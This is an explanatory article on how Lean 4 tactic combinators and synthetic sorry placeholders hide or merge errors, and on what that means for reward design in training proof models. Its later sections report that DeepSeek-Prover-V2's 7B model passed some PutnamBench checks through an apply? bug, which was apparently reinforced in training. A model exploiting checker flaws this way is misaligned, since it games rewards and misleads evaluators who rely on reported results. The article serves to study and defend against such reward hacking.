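# Tactics That Hide Errors in Formal Proofs, and How Training Rewards Should Treat Them

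## What does a training pipeline see when a formal proof fails?

A proof assistant is a program that mechanically checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes Lean 4, the current version of Lean, as the usual choice of mathematicians and AI researchers. Lean can check proofs without human help, which makes it a convenient source of rewards for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a language model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and a program turns the result into a numerical reward.

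On hard problems most attempts fail, and developers score the failures differently. Some give every failed proof the same score. Others use Lean's error messages to give partial credit, assuming that a proof with fewer errors, or errors that occur later, is closer to a correct one. But a Lean proof can contain commands that catch errors, so that several distinct failures produce one general message or none. A model might then raise its score by writing proofs that produce fewer error messages but prove nothing more. How serious this problem is depends first on how Lean reports errors.

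### From script to verdict

Here is a short proof that addition and multiplication of natural numbers both commute.

```lean
theorem comm_both (a b : Nat) :
    a + b = b + a ∧ a * b = b * a := by
  constructor
  · exact Nat.add_comm a b
  · exact Nat.mul_comm a b
```

The lines after `by` form a script of tactics, the commands that build a proof. Tactics work on goals, which are statements that still need a proof, each with the assumptions available for proving it. The ordered list of open goals is the proof state. A tactic either succeeds, leaving zero or more new goals, or fails, according to the *Tactic Proofs* chapter of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference.

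The script above starts with a single goal, the whole statement. The tactic `constructor` splits the "and" into two goals, one for each equation. Each bullet (the dot) selects the first open goal, and the tactics after it must close that goal. Here `exact` closes each goal with a library theorem that matches it. After the second bullet, no goals remain.

As the tactics run, they build a proof term, an expression in Lean's underlying logic that serves as evidence for the theorem. This happens during elaboration, the stage that translates what people write into a much smaller core language. Lean accepts nothing until the kernel, a compact type checker, has checked the finished term. The kernel examines only the term, whichever tactics produced it, so a bug in a tactic can cause, at worst, "a confusing error message, rather than an incorrect proof", in the words of the Lean Language Reference.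 The reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* also mentions independent reimplementations of the kernel, in Rust and in Lean itself, against which developers can compare its results.

The kernel's guarantee is reassuring for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem holds. It is less so for someone who plans to score the error messages, because it covers accepted proofs, and nearly all the information a pipeline gets about a failed proof comes from elaboration. Lean's developers also designed those messages for a person using Lean interactively. The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* describes a system in which a person works on a file and watches the output change.

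### Exceptions and error recovery

Suppose a model attempts the same theorem with `rfl`, a tactic that closes an equation when both sides compute to the same thing. With `a` and `b` unknown, neither pair of sides does, so `rfl` fails on both goals even though both equations are true. The model might write the attempt as a flat script, without bullets:

```lean
  constructor
  rfl
  rfl
```

Lean logs one error. A failing tactic throws an exception, which abandons the current computation. The Lean Language Reference's *The Tactic Language* compares failures to exceptions that "bubble up until handled" by surrounding code. Nothing in the flat script handles the exception, so the run ends at the first `rfl` and the second never executes. A linter, a tool that checks style, may still warn about the second `rfl`. Yang (2025) complained on the Lean community's chat server that after an error "every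 next line gets flagged" as unreachable, and that a different linter marked the failing line itself as a tactic that did nothing.

Now put a bullet in front of each `rfl`:

```lean
  constructor
  · rfl
  · rfl
```

This time Lean logs two errors, even though the tactics are the same, they fail for the same reasons, and neither script has proved either equation. Lean logs both because a bullet handles the exception immediately. Lean's programming documentation describes the routine: close the goal with the given tactic, and if that fails, "log the error and admit". Admitting a goal marks it as closed without a proof. Lean then checks the next bullet, so a person repairing a long proof can see all the broken parts at once. This behaviour is called error recovery, and named `case` blocks have it too.

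Programmers who write tools for Lean also have trouble detecting when a tactic fails. Breitner (2023), in *Catching all tactic errors*, wanted a simple yes or no on whether a tactic solves a goal, but couldn't rely on exceptions. When the tactic contained a bullet, Lean logged the error without throwing an exception. Checking the log for errors was awkward too, because the log is shared with everything else in the file. Kyle Miller replied that a switch can turn off error recovery while a tactic runs. Some of Lean's combinators, the constructs that build a tactic out of other tactics, use that switch, which is one way they can alter an error report.

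The placeholder that fills an admitted goal is `sorry`. People also write it by hand to stub out unfinished parts of a proof, and Lean then issues a warning. A `sorry` that Lean inserts after an error is called synthetic. Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* notes that synthetic placeholders tend to suppress further errors and do not trigger the usual warning, since an error message should already be in the log. This removes clutter for human readers, but a program that counts messages can miss later mistakes that depend on the missing piece.

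Intermediate claims follow a similar pattern. The tactic `have` states a claim, proves it, and adds it to the assumptions for the rest of the script:

```lean
  have h₁ : a + b = b + a := by rfl
  have h₂ : a * b = b * a := by rfl
  exact ⟨h₁, h₂⟩
```

Each claim has its own short script after `by`. When that script fails, Lean logs the error, fills the gap with a placeholder and adds the claim anyway. So the attempt produces two errors, but none on the last line, which combines the two unproved claims into the final result.

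A small change of notation can change which errors Lean reports. van Doorn (2024), in *have tactic error recovery*, posted two short proofs that contain the same mistake inside a `have`. In the version with a nested `by`, Lean reported only the expected error. In the version that gave the claim's proof directly as a term, Lean also reported "no goals to be solved" on the following line, where nothing was wrong. A placeholder had taken the place of the entire remaining goal, so the next tactic had nothing to work on. A flat script therefore does not always halt at its first mistake, because an error inside a term can turn into a placeholder before any exception leaves the tactic, and then the script keeps going.

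Lean logs a different error when no tactic fails but the proof is incomplete. If someone deletes the second bullet from the correct proof at the start, every remaining tactic succeeds, but Lean reports an "unsolved goals" error that displays `a * b = b * a`. The error shows which goal is still open, but not whether or how the author tried to prove it.

The number of errors is thus a poor measure of how much of a theorem remains unproved. A flat script with two failing steps yields one error and proves neither equation. A bulleted script with one failing step and one correct step also yields one error, but it proves half the theorem. If both bulleted steps fail, the script yields two errors, and a score that subtracts points for each error will rank it below the flat script, although neither script proves either equation.

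### What the checking server returns

A training run may need to check a very large number of proofs, so developers put a server between the model and Lean. Many of these servers build on the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), a program that keeps Lean running, accepts code and sends back structured data. According to Lean's documentation for the REPL, a response contains a list of messages, each with a severity (information, warning or error), a start and end position in the code, and text. A separate list gives each place where the code contains `sorry`, along with the goal it stands in for. On request, the REPL also returns every tactic in the file with its position and the goals it faced. For the bulleted attempt above, the list of messages would contain two errors, one at each use of `rfl`.

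Dos Santos and colleagues built the Kimina Lean Server for reinforcement learning and used it to train the Kimina-Prover models. It runs many copies of the REPL in parallel and keeps large libraries loaded between requests. On 64 processor cores, it checked 9,419 proofs in just under eight minutes, an average of 0.051 seconds per proof; without the preloaded libraries, the average was 0.099 seconds. For each script, the server returns Lean's messages, the elapsed time and, optionally, the info tree, a record that Lean makes during elaboration and that includes the proof state at each point. The server can split this record into steps that show the goals before and after each tactic. The info tree is much richer than the message log because a program can use it to compare the open goals before and after a tactic, whether or not the tactic caused an error.

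Checking proofs takes computing power, and the amount available varies widely. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes training with 64 Lean workers on a shared university cluster, and cites 640 processor cores for Kimina-Prover Preview. Pipelines also set time limits, which cause failures that have little to do with errors in the proof. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) allowed 15 seconds per attempt. They tried limits between 5 and 30 seconds, and 5 seconds gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often overran it and too few attempts earned a usable reward.

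A Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove the intended statement, because Lean lets users add new axioms and write programs that extend the language. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean code, therefore distinguishes a tool that compiles a file and reports the messages from a stricter one that also rejects `sorry` and any axiom outside a list of three standard ones. Since July 2026, the compiling tool from Axiom, which runs the service, has reported `sorry` as a warning, so a pipeline that looked only at errors would accept an unfinished proof. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar precaution in a prover that works at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once its search finds a proof, the prover writes it out as a complete file and runs that through Lean again to catch errors from the kernel and to see which axioms the proof uses.

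### From report to reward

A success-only reward depends only on the final verdict. It is usually 1 for a proof that passes every check and 0 otherwise, so the layout of a failed script cannot affect its score. An error-graded reward scores failed proofs by the number, kind or position of their errors.

The attraction of grading comes from the scarcity of successes, and it is easiest to see in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method in this field. For each problem the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes an advantage for every answer:

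$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Other terms in the method keep each update small and the model close to a reference version of itself. If one of eight attempts succeeds, and attempts are scored 1 or 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct proof then gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed proof gets about −0.4. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

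The hardest problems, where a model has most to learn, are the most likely to produce groups in which every attempt fails, and the computing time spent on those groups is wasted. Standard GRPO also applies one advantage to all the tokens in an answer, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If a failed proof has nineteen sound steps and one bad one, all twenty are penalised equally. Kim and Yun give the sparseness of this feedback as their reason for using Lean's error log to score individual tactics. When they trained on success alone, performance improved gradually and levelled off relatively low.

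An error-graded reward gives the eight failures different scores, so their advantages are no longer zero and training can continue. But because none of the eight proved the theorem, the error report alone determines which ones the model learns to imitate.

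## How do try, first, any_goals and chained tactics change the error report?

Bullets log the exceptions they catch, but most of Lean's combinators catch exceptions without logging them. These combinators are useful because one line can run the same tactic on a dozen similar cases, or try several tactics on a goal when nobody knows in advance which will work. However, a tactic inside one can fail without its own error appearing in the log.

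### When a tactic succeeds

A combinator's next step depends on whether a tactic succeeded or failed. In Lean, a tactic succeeds if it throws no error, even if it doesn't close the goal or make it easier.

Zhai (2024), in *confusion about how to orelse*, ran into this on the Lean community's chat server. The theorem was that 1/x + 1 = (x+1)/x for a positive real number x. Two tactics in a row prove it: `field_simp`, which clears denominators, and `ring`, which proves equations that follow from the ordinary rules of addition and multiplication. Zhai then offered Lean a choice between `ring` alone and the working pair:

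```lean
  first | ring | (field_simp; ring)
```

The combinator `first` runs the alternatives between the bars in order and stops at the first one that succeeds. Zhai expected `ring` alone to fail and Lean to move on to the pair, and the language model Claude Sonnet predicted the same. Instead Lean reported an unsolved goal, 1 + x⁻¹ = x·x⁻¹ + x⁻¹. When `ring` can't prove an equation, it rewrites both sides in a standard form and stops. Because `ring` had thrown no error, `first` treated it as a success and never ran the pair, so Lean rejected the script even though it contained a complete proof of the theorem.

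Daniel Weber replied that success here means "throws no errors", and suggested replacing `ring` with `(ring; done)`. The tactic `done` fails if any goals are still open, so the first alternative now fails, Lean tries the second, and the proof goes through.

The same confusion can arise without any automation. Cha (2025), in *when does a branch in the first combinator change the goal?*, had the assumption `hr : r` and wanted to prove "p or q or r". One of Cha's attempts was this:

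```lean
  first | apply Or.inr | exact Or.inr (Or.inr hr)
```

Here `apply Or.inr` discards the left side of the "or" and leaves "q or r" to prove. The second alternative is a full proof, but Lean never runs it. Cha asked how `apply Or.inr` could count as a success when a script with only that tactic produced an error. Jovan Gerbscheid answered that the error doesn't come from `apply`. When no tactics remain, Lean checks whether every goal is closed, and that check produces the unsolved-goals error. In Cha's example Lean placed the error at line 1, column 47, the position of the word `by` that starts the block, whereas it places a failing tactic's error at the tactic itself.

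Tactics differ in how easily they succeed. `omega`, `exact` and `assumption` (which looks for an assumption that matches the goal) either close a goal or fail. `simp`, which simplifies a goal with rules from the library, succeeds if it changes anything. If it turns one hard goal into another, no exception occurs, so Lean logs nothing at that line and there is no error for a combinator to hide.

Some tactics also have a combinator built in. The source code on doc-next-gen's *Init.Tactics*, a documentation page for Lean's basic tactics, shows that the common rewriting tactic `rw` expands into `rewrite` followed by a restricted form of `rfl` wrapped in `try`. So a script can run `try` dozens of times without containing the word.

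### first and try

Before each alternative except the last, `first` saves the proof state and turns off error recovery. If the alternative throws an exception, Lean restores the saved state, including the message log, and tries the next alternative. Lean's documentation for tactic programmers calls this a "backtracking try/catch". The last alternative runs without this mechanism, so its exception passes to whatever surrounds the `first`. When every alternative fails, the log therefore contains only the last one's error.

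Lean has to turn recovery off for `first` to work. If a tactic inside a bullet failed with recovery on, the alternative containing it would still finish without throwing an exception, and `first` would stop there even though the alternative had proved nothing. With recovery off, the bullet throws its exception and Lean tries the next alternative. The missing error messages are a side effect of making this search reliable.

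The order of the alternatives in `first` determines which error is reported. If `first | omega | assumption` fails, the log contains only the error from `assumption`, which says that no assumption matches. It omits the error from `omega`, which describes a possible counterexample and is much more useful for a repair. The Lean Language Reference also notes that Lean has no operator for telling different reasons for failure apart. Inside `first`, a misspelt lemma name and a hard goal both make Lean try the next alternative.

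`try t` is short for `first | t | skip`, where `skip` does nothing and always succeeds, so `try` can't fail. If `t` throws an exception, Lean restores the earlier state and the script continues with the goal unchanged.

Lean treats everything inside a `try` as one unit. In `try (simp; omega)`, if `simp` simplifies the goal and `omega` then fails, Lean also undoes the simplification. Lean keeps the simplification if `try simp` and `try omega` are on separate lines. The two scripts would prove the same amount and produce the same number of errors, but the unsolved-goals error would show different goals.

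A goal that `try` leaves open normally causes an error later. If nothing closes it, Lean shows it in the unsolved-goals error at the end of the block. If a later tactic depends on it, that tactic may fail instead, and Lean then reports the error at a line that could be correct.

### repeat

`repeat t` runs `t` until it fails, then undoes any partial changes from the failed round. Like `try`, `repeat t` can't fail. The Lean Language Reference defines a similar loop, `rep`, as an example of a custom tactic, and expands `rep t` to `first | t; rep t | skip`. Because `skip` is the last alternative, `rep t` succeeds even if `t` fails in the first round. On a goal that `omega` can't prove, `repeat omega` is a no-op, meaning it runs without error and leaves the proof state unchanged.

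Another of Cha's scripts gives a sense of how many exceptions a correct proof can involve. It proves "p or q or r" from `hr : r` in one line:

```lean
  repeat (first | apply Or.inl; assumption | apply Or.inr | assumption)
```

In the first round, Lean chooses the left side, p, finds no matching assumption, then goes back and chooses the right side. The second round does the same with q. In the third round, the goal is just r. Neither `apply` works because r is not an "or", but `assumption` closes the goal with `hr`. In the fourth round, no goals remain, so all three alternatives fail and the loop stops. By then Lean has caught seven exceptions, but the log is empty and the theorem is proved.

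A loop around a tactic that never fails runs forever. `repeat (all_goals t)` is a common mistake, because `all_goals` succeeds when no goals are left. In a training pipeline, this would appear as a timeout instead of an error.

Lean also has stricter loops. `repeat1' t` applies `t` to every goal and to the goals that result, and fails if `t` succeeds on none of the original goals. `iterate 3 t` requires exactly three runs of `t`.

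### any_goals, all_goals and the chaining combinator

Most tactics work only on the first open goal. `all_goals t` and `any_goals t` run `t` on each open goal and collect whatever goals remain. According to the Lean Language Reference for Lean 4.28.0, `all_goals` fails if `t` fails on any goal, while `any_goals` fails only if `t` fails on all of them. The reference compares `any_goals t` to `all_goals try t`, except that at least one application has to succeed. A single success can therefore hide any number of failures. For example, `any_goals simp` succeeds if `simp` changes one goal out of twenty, even if it doesn't close that goal.

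The rule for `any_goals` has been stable. Brown CS1951x's *Lean 4 tactic index* (2023), a university course's list of tactics in Mathlib (Lean's main mathematics library), gives the same rule more briefly. `all_goals` has changed more. The language changes listed in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.15.0 (2025-01-04)* (2025) include "make all_goals admit goals on failure". When `t` fails on a goal, Lean now admits the goal, as it does after a failed bullet, so the goal doesn't appear again in an unsolved-goals error at the end of the block.

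The release note does not specify how many errors Lean logs when `t` fails on several goals. A bullet logs one error for each goal it admits, and `all_goals` probably does the same, with every error at the position of `t` in the script. Whatever the number, `all_goals` reports failures that `any_goals` hides.

`all_goals` admits a failed goal only when error recovery is on, and `try` turns recovery off, so the order of nested combinators matters. Suppose `omega` can prove only the first of three goals. `all_goals try omega` closes that goal and leaves the other two open. In `try all_goals omega`, the failure on the second goal makes `all_goals` throw an exception, and `try` then restores the state from before the line, so all three goals are open again.

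The chaining combinator `t <;> s` runs `t` on the first goal and then runs `s` on every goal that `t` produced. The Lean Language Reference illustrates it with the goal x < 3, where x equals 1 or 2. The tactic `cases` splits this into two goals, one for each value. If a plain semicolon joins `cases` to `simp`, Lean simplifies only the first goal and the second stays open. With `<;>`, `simp` closes both.

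The chain `t <;> s` fails if `s` fails on any of the goals that `t` produces. Lean translates the second half of the chain into `all_goals s`, restricted to those goals, so the two produce the same kind of error report. Authors who want to keep whatever progress `s` makes write `t <;> try s`. If `t` leaves no goals, `s` never runs, and a mistake in `s` does not appear in the log.

Zhai had also tried the chain `ring <;> (field_simp; ring)`. The first `ring` rearranged the equation without proving it, and `field_simp` then closed the goal. The last `ring` had nothing left to do, so Lean reported "no goals to be solved". The proof was already complete, and the script's only error was the extra `ring` at the end.

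Error reports also vary with the version of Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.14.0 (2024-12-02)* (2024) records that `apply` and `simp` stopped disabling error recovery, so that editors could display more helpful information about mistakes in terms. Since then, Lean can log an error about a faulty term and let the tactic continue with a placeholder, where earlier versions would have thrown an exception. Recovery is still off inside a `try`, so a faulty term there makes the whole step fail without an error message. Error counts from two versions of Lean are therefore not strictly comparable, even for identical scripts.

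### One theorem, several error reports

The effects are easiest to compare on one theorem with three parts. It states that if a and b are natural numbers with a < b, then a ≤ b, a·a ≤ b·b and a·b ≤ b·b.

```lean
theorem three_bounds (a b : Nat) (h : a < b) :
    a ≤ b ∧ a * a ≤ b * b ∧ a * b ≤ b * b := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · omega
  · omega
  · omega
```

The `refine` line splits the statement into three goals, one for each question mark. `omega` handles linear arithmetic, which means sums, comparisons and multiplication by fixed numbers. It proves a ≤ b from a < b. It doesn't handle products of two variables, so it treats a·a and b·b as unknown numbers unrelated to a and b, and fails on the second and third goals even though both are true. `exact Nat.mul_le_mul (Nat.le_of_lt h) (Nat.le_of_lt h)` would prove the second, and a small variation would prove the third.

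Here are four other ways of writing the same attempt:

```lean
  -- flat sequence
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  omega
  omega
  omega

  -- with try
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  try omega
  try omega
  try omega

  -- with any_goals
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  any_goals omega

  -- with all_goals
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  all_goals omega
```

The table gives the messages that follow from the documented behaviour in Lean 4.15 and later, with two other combinations for comparison. The middle column lists the goals `omega` runs on, in order.

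| Tactics after `refine` | Goals `omega` runs on | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|
| `· omega`, three times | 1, 2, 3 | Two `omega` errors, on separate lines |
| `omega`, three times | 1, 2 | One `omega` error, on the second `omega` |
| `try omega`, three times | 1, 2, 2 | One unsolved-goals error that displays goals 2 and 3 |
| `any_goals omega` | 1, 2, 3 | One unsolved-goals error that displays goals 2 and 3 |
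| `all_goals omega` | 1, 2, 3 | Probably two `omega` errors, at the same position |
| `all_goals try omega` | 1, 2, 3 | One unsolved-goals error that displays goals 2 and 3 |
| `· try omega`, three times | 1, 2, 3 | Two unsolved-goals errors, one for each failing bullet |

Every version proves only a ≤ b, and Lean rejects them all, but the bulleted script produces twice as many errors as the version with `try`. The gap widens with the number of goals. If `omega` could prove one goal out of ten, bullets would produce nine errors and `any_goals` would still produce one.

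In the `try` row, the second `try omega` fails on goal 2 and leaves it in place, so the third `try omega` runs on goal 2 again and the script never reaches goal 3. If `omega` could have proved goal 3, this script would still have left it unproved, while `any_goals` would have proved it.

Putting `try` inside bullets doesn't reduce the number of errors. Lean checks for unsolved goals at the end of each bullet, so it still reports each failure, but as an unsolved-goals error. The same holds for intermediate claims with `have`, because each nested `by` starts a block with its own check. Several failures merge into one error only when a combinator catches them and their goals stay open until the end of the same block.

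Fewer errors don't always mean less information. The unsolved-goals error shows both remaining goals and their assumptions in full, so a program could count them by reading the message. The flat script also produces one error, but it stops at the second goal, so a·b ≤ b·b never appears in the report. `try` and `any_goals` remove the reason for each failure and its place in the script. They replace two `omega` errors, each giving a possible counterexample and a line number, with a single message at the word `by`.

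### Strict counterparts

Many of the quiet constructs have a stricter version that fails when the work is incomplete. The simplest is `done`, and Brown CS1951x lists an underscore in place of a tactic as another way to write the same check. Among grouping constructs, a bullet requires its goal to be closed by the end, while parentheses and `focus`, which confines tactics to one goal, do not. `case` behaves like a bullet for a named goal, but its variant `case'` neither checks that the goal is closed nor fills it with a placeholder after a failure.

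Automation tactics also often come in loose and strict versions. `simp` may stop halfway, but `simpa` fails if it can't close the goal after simplifying. Mathlib's `abel`, which does algebra with addition, has a strict form, `abel1`, that fails unless it can prove the equation. The strict form of `ring` is `ring1`, and Zhai could have avoided the problem with `first | ring1 | (field_simp; ring1)`. Mathlib's tactic for category theory, `aesop_cat`, fails when it can't solve the goal. Its loose version has the deliberately awkward name `aesop_cat_nonterminal` and a warning to use it "only for exploration", because a loose call in the middle of a finished proof tends to break when the library changes.

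Lean's developers have continued this practice in newer tools. The automatic tactic `grind` has an interactive mode in which people guide it step by step. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean 4.25.0 gave that mode its own `first`, `try`, `any_goals`, `all_goals` and `<;>`. The same release made the mode's `finish` step fail and report diagnostics when the goal stays open.

Other strict constructs only require that a tactic change something. In Rocq, `progress t` fails if `t` leaves the goals unchanged, and Mathlib has a similar `fail_if_no_progress`. Rocq's `solve` accepts a tactic only if it finishes the goal. The chapter *Tacticals* in an old manual for Coq, as Rocq was then called, gives its error message as "Cannot solve the goal". Rocq can also run a tactic on all goals in parallel with `par`. According to the Rocq manual, the tactic must then either solve its goal completely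 or do nothing.

Making a tactic stricter helps only if the exception it throws can reach the log. In the worked example, `try (omega; done)` would behave like `try omega`, because `try` catches a failure of `done` just as it catches a failure of `omega`. A `done` on the last line, after the three uses of `try`, would produce one error showing the two open goals, which Lean reports anyway. To get the separate `omega` errors back, the proof must drop the combinator that catches them or replace it with one that lets failures through, such as a bullet or `all_goals`. `done` is useful after tactics like `ring` and `simp` that stop early without throwing an exception.

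### From LCF to Lean

These combinators date from the 1970s, when Robin Milner and colleagues at Edinburgh built LCF, a program for proving theorems about computation, and designed the language ML for writing its proof procedures. A tactic in LCF was an ML function that took a goal and returned a list of smaller goals, along with a recipe for combining their proofs into a proof of the original. If the tactic didn't apply, it raised an exception. A tactical was a function that built new tactics from old ones, and tacticals such as ORELSE worked by catching these exceptions. HOL, a later system in the same family, keeps the old names. HOL's *TRY* has the description "Makes a tactic have no effect rather than fail", and HOL's *ALLGOALS* equates the chaining tactical THEN with running the second tactic on every goal from the first, much as Lean does with `<;>`.

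In Rocq, a plain semicolon chains tactics. Rocq's `try` works on each focused goal separately, so it resembles Lean's `all_goals try` when several goals are open. Rocq's `repeat` stops when a tactic makes no progress, whereas Lean's stops only when the tactic fails, so repeating a step that changes nothing can loop forever in Lean but not in Rocq. Rocq users can also give a failure a numerical level. If the level is positive, `try` lowers it by one and passes the failure on, so a failure with a high enough level can escape several nested uses of `try`. Isabelle tactics return a sequence of possible next proof states instead of raising an exception on failure, and an empty sequence means that the tactic failed. The Isabelle reference manual, in a copy kept by Neuper, lists two elementary tactics for use with tacticals. `all_tac` always succeeds and changes nothing, and `no_tac` always fails.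 Isabelle defines `TRY tac` as `tac ORELSE all_tac`, the same construction as Lean's `first` with `skip` at the end.

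## How can a failed proof produce no error message at all?

Combinators can merge several errors into one, but `try` on its own can't make an unfinished proof look finished, because Lean still reports the goals left open. For a failed proof to log no errors, something has to close the goal without proving it. A synthetic `sorry` can do this, and Lean also suppresses later messages that contain one. Suppressing them is reasonable as long as the code that inserted the `sorry` has already logged an error. In Lean 4.9.0, a search tactic called `apply?` inserted synthetic `sorry`s without logging anything, and in May 2025 Lean users discovered that some published "proofs" from a leading AI prover relied on it.

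### The apply? bug

`apply?` searches the library for theorems that might apply to the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them closes the goal, the tactic fills it with a placeholder. Eric Wieser, a Lean user, said this is probably because people would otherwise see an unsolved-goals error about a goal they were still working on, and a linter would flag `apply?` as doing nothing.

The placeholder did little harm by itself. If someone used `apply?` to "prove" `False`, a statement that has no proof, Lean 4.9.0 warned that the declaration used `sorry`. But Lean gives that warning late, when it adds the finished theorem to the environment, its record of accepted definitions and theorems. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, showed that a second mistake could end the process before Lean got that far. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, shortened the example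 to three lines:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

The second line has no mathematical purpose. Lean sorts types into levels called universes, to avoid paradoxes about types that contain themselves, and `Type _` leaves the level unspecified. Lean turns the unspecified level into a parameter of the theorem. The statement of `f` doesn't mention any such parameter, so Lean should report an error. In Lean 4.9.0 this happened instead:

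1. `apply?` found nothing that closed the goal and filled it with a synthetic `sorry`, without logging an error.
2. Lean checked the universe levels and threw an exception about the stray parameter.
3. The error message included the body of the proof, and therefore the synthetic `sorry`. Lean assumed that it had already reported the underlying problem and dropped the message.
4. The exception still stopped elaboration, so Lean never added `f` to the environment, never sent it to the kernel and never gave the warning about `sorry`.

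Zhu tested this explanation by replacing `apply?` with a placeholder written by hand. Lean reported nothing when the placeholder was marked as synthetic, but it reported the universe error once the mark was removed.

The editor showed no errors or warnings, and a build that treats every warning as a failure succeeded. The only sign of the failure was the list of suggestions from `apply?`, which Lean classes as information.

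Morrison called this a "user interface bug (dropped error message)" rather than a soundness bug, which would let someone establish a false theorem and use it to prove other things. Here the kernel had accepted nothing, and any later proof that tried to use `f` failed with an "unknown identifier" error. Morrison compared the situation to redefining the `theorem` command to do nothing, in which case the file would compile but contain no theorems. Morrison thinks anyone who runs an AI pipeline or an automatic grader should check afterwards that the theorem exists.

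Lean's developers had already fixed the original bug in version 4.13.0, months before anyone reported it. They had moved the universe check to a later stage and added some error recovery, so elaboration could continue and the warning about `sorry` appeared. While tracing that change, Zhu found a related bug in the then-current release, triggered by putting `apply?` inside the type of a definition marked `partial`, a keyword for functions that may not terminate. Lean should have reported that the definition was not a function, but it gave no errors or warnings. Morrison announced a fix two days later, for version 4.20.0-rc3. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives 4.20.0 as the version that fixed the original bug, but that version fixed the `partial` case.

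### How the false proofs came to light

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 30 April 2025, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The first version of the paper, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), reports that the larger model solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems. It also solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from an undergraduate mathematics competition.

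The paper also reported that the 7B model had unexpectedly solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger model could not, raising the combined total to 62. It often did so with library theorems about cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

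A day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a chat thread started by Jiang (2025), that both proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing difficult. Other Lean users began testing the proofs. One of the proofs is about an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The problem is to show that if the matrix contains an a × b block of ones, then ab ≤ n. The model's proof converts ab and n into cardinals and back, which changes nothing, and leaves the inequality, which is the whole problem, to `apply?`.

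The detour through cardinals did introduce a stray universe level, though, of the same kind as `Type _`, because cardinals belong to universe levels. The paper described this detour as a mathematical skill, but in this proof it was the second ingredient of the bug.

DeepSeek had also released 439 miniF2F proofs, and a text search found `apply?` in one of them. That proof needed the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, stated it as an intermediate claim, and used `apply?` in place of its proof. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, therefore counted at least three affected proofs, one from miniF2F and two from PutnamBench. The evidence for one of the Putnam proofs is slightly weaker, because its printed text has an indentation error and nobody in Jiang's thread could run it as it stood.

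Plain Lean 4.9.0 also gave no error message, which ruled out two early explanations. Some people had suspected the Lean REPL, and others thought that the suggestions from `apply?`, about 800 lines of them for the miniF2F proof, had pushed the real errors past a display limit. The checker on the Kimina Lean Server immediately flagged the matrix proof as dependent on `sorry`.

### A success-only reward was exposed too

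Ren and colleagues trained with GRPO and a success-only reward. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the project earlier, said in Jiang's thread that the previous model's checker relied on Lean's messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. So the pipeline probably counted a proof as successful when Lean produced no error message. A success-only reward is safe from misleading error reports only if the pipeline determines success without relying on those reports.

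Training probably reinforced the trick, but DeepSeek has not published the training attempts that would settle the matter. The benchmark results also suggest that it did. When the 7B model wrote proofs without reasoning first, it solved 23 Putnam problems with 1,024 attempts at each. It solved only 11 with reasoning, and the larger model solved 16 without reasoning. On miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of textbook problems, reasoning and larger size both helped, as they normally do. False proofs on PutnamBench would explain the reversal there.

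Some people in the thread wondered why the models didn't use `apply?` everywhere, since it seemed able to close any goal. One reason may be that the tactic alone earned no reward. The checker accepted the proof only if it also contained a stray universe level, and few ordinary competition problems give a reason to mention cardinals.

### What DeepSeek corrected

The larger model's PutnamBench score fell from 49 to 47 because two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier than the original problems. The drop was not due to `apply?`, since all 49 proofs passed when George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, checked them with a strict verification tool. Tsoukalas found the two mistakes by reading the problems. DeepSeek's model did not solve the corrected versions, and the official result became 47 of 657 in June 2025. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a 2026 paper on a competing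 prover, compares its own score of 86 with the corrected 47.

DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. As participants in Jiang's thread reported, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and describes the behaviour as "noticeably absent" from the larger model's output. DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its published files. In the larger model's results table, the score for one category of miniF2F validation problems fell from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18.

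The faulty proof more likely came from a 7B prover than from the larger model, although one participant took that change as evidence that the larger model had written it after all. The first version of the paper attributes 220 of the 222 validation results to an earlier stage of training, in which a general-purpose model split problems into parts and the 7B prover solved them. The larger model added only two, both in a different category. This may be worse for training, because Ren and colleagues added proofs that passed the checker to the data for later rounds, so the next model could have learned to imitate a false proof.

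### Which checks catch a missing theorem

The `apply?` bug got past some checks that sound stricter than reading messages. For example, lean4checker runs the theorems in a compiled file through the kernel again to guard against tampering with the environment. But the faulty theorem had never entered the environment, so lean4checker had nothing to reject.

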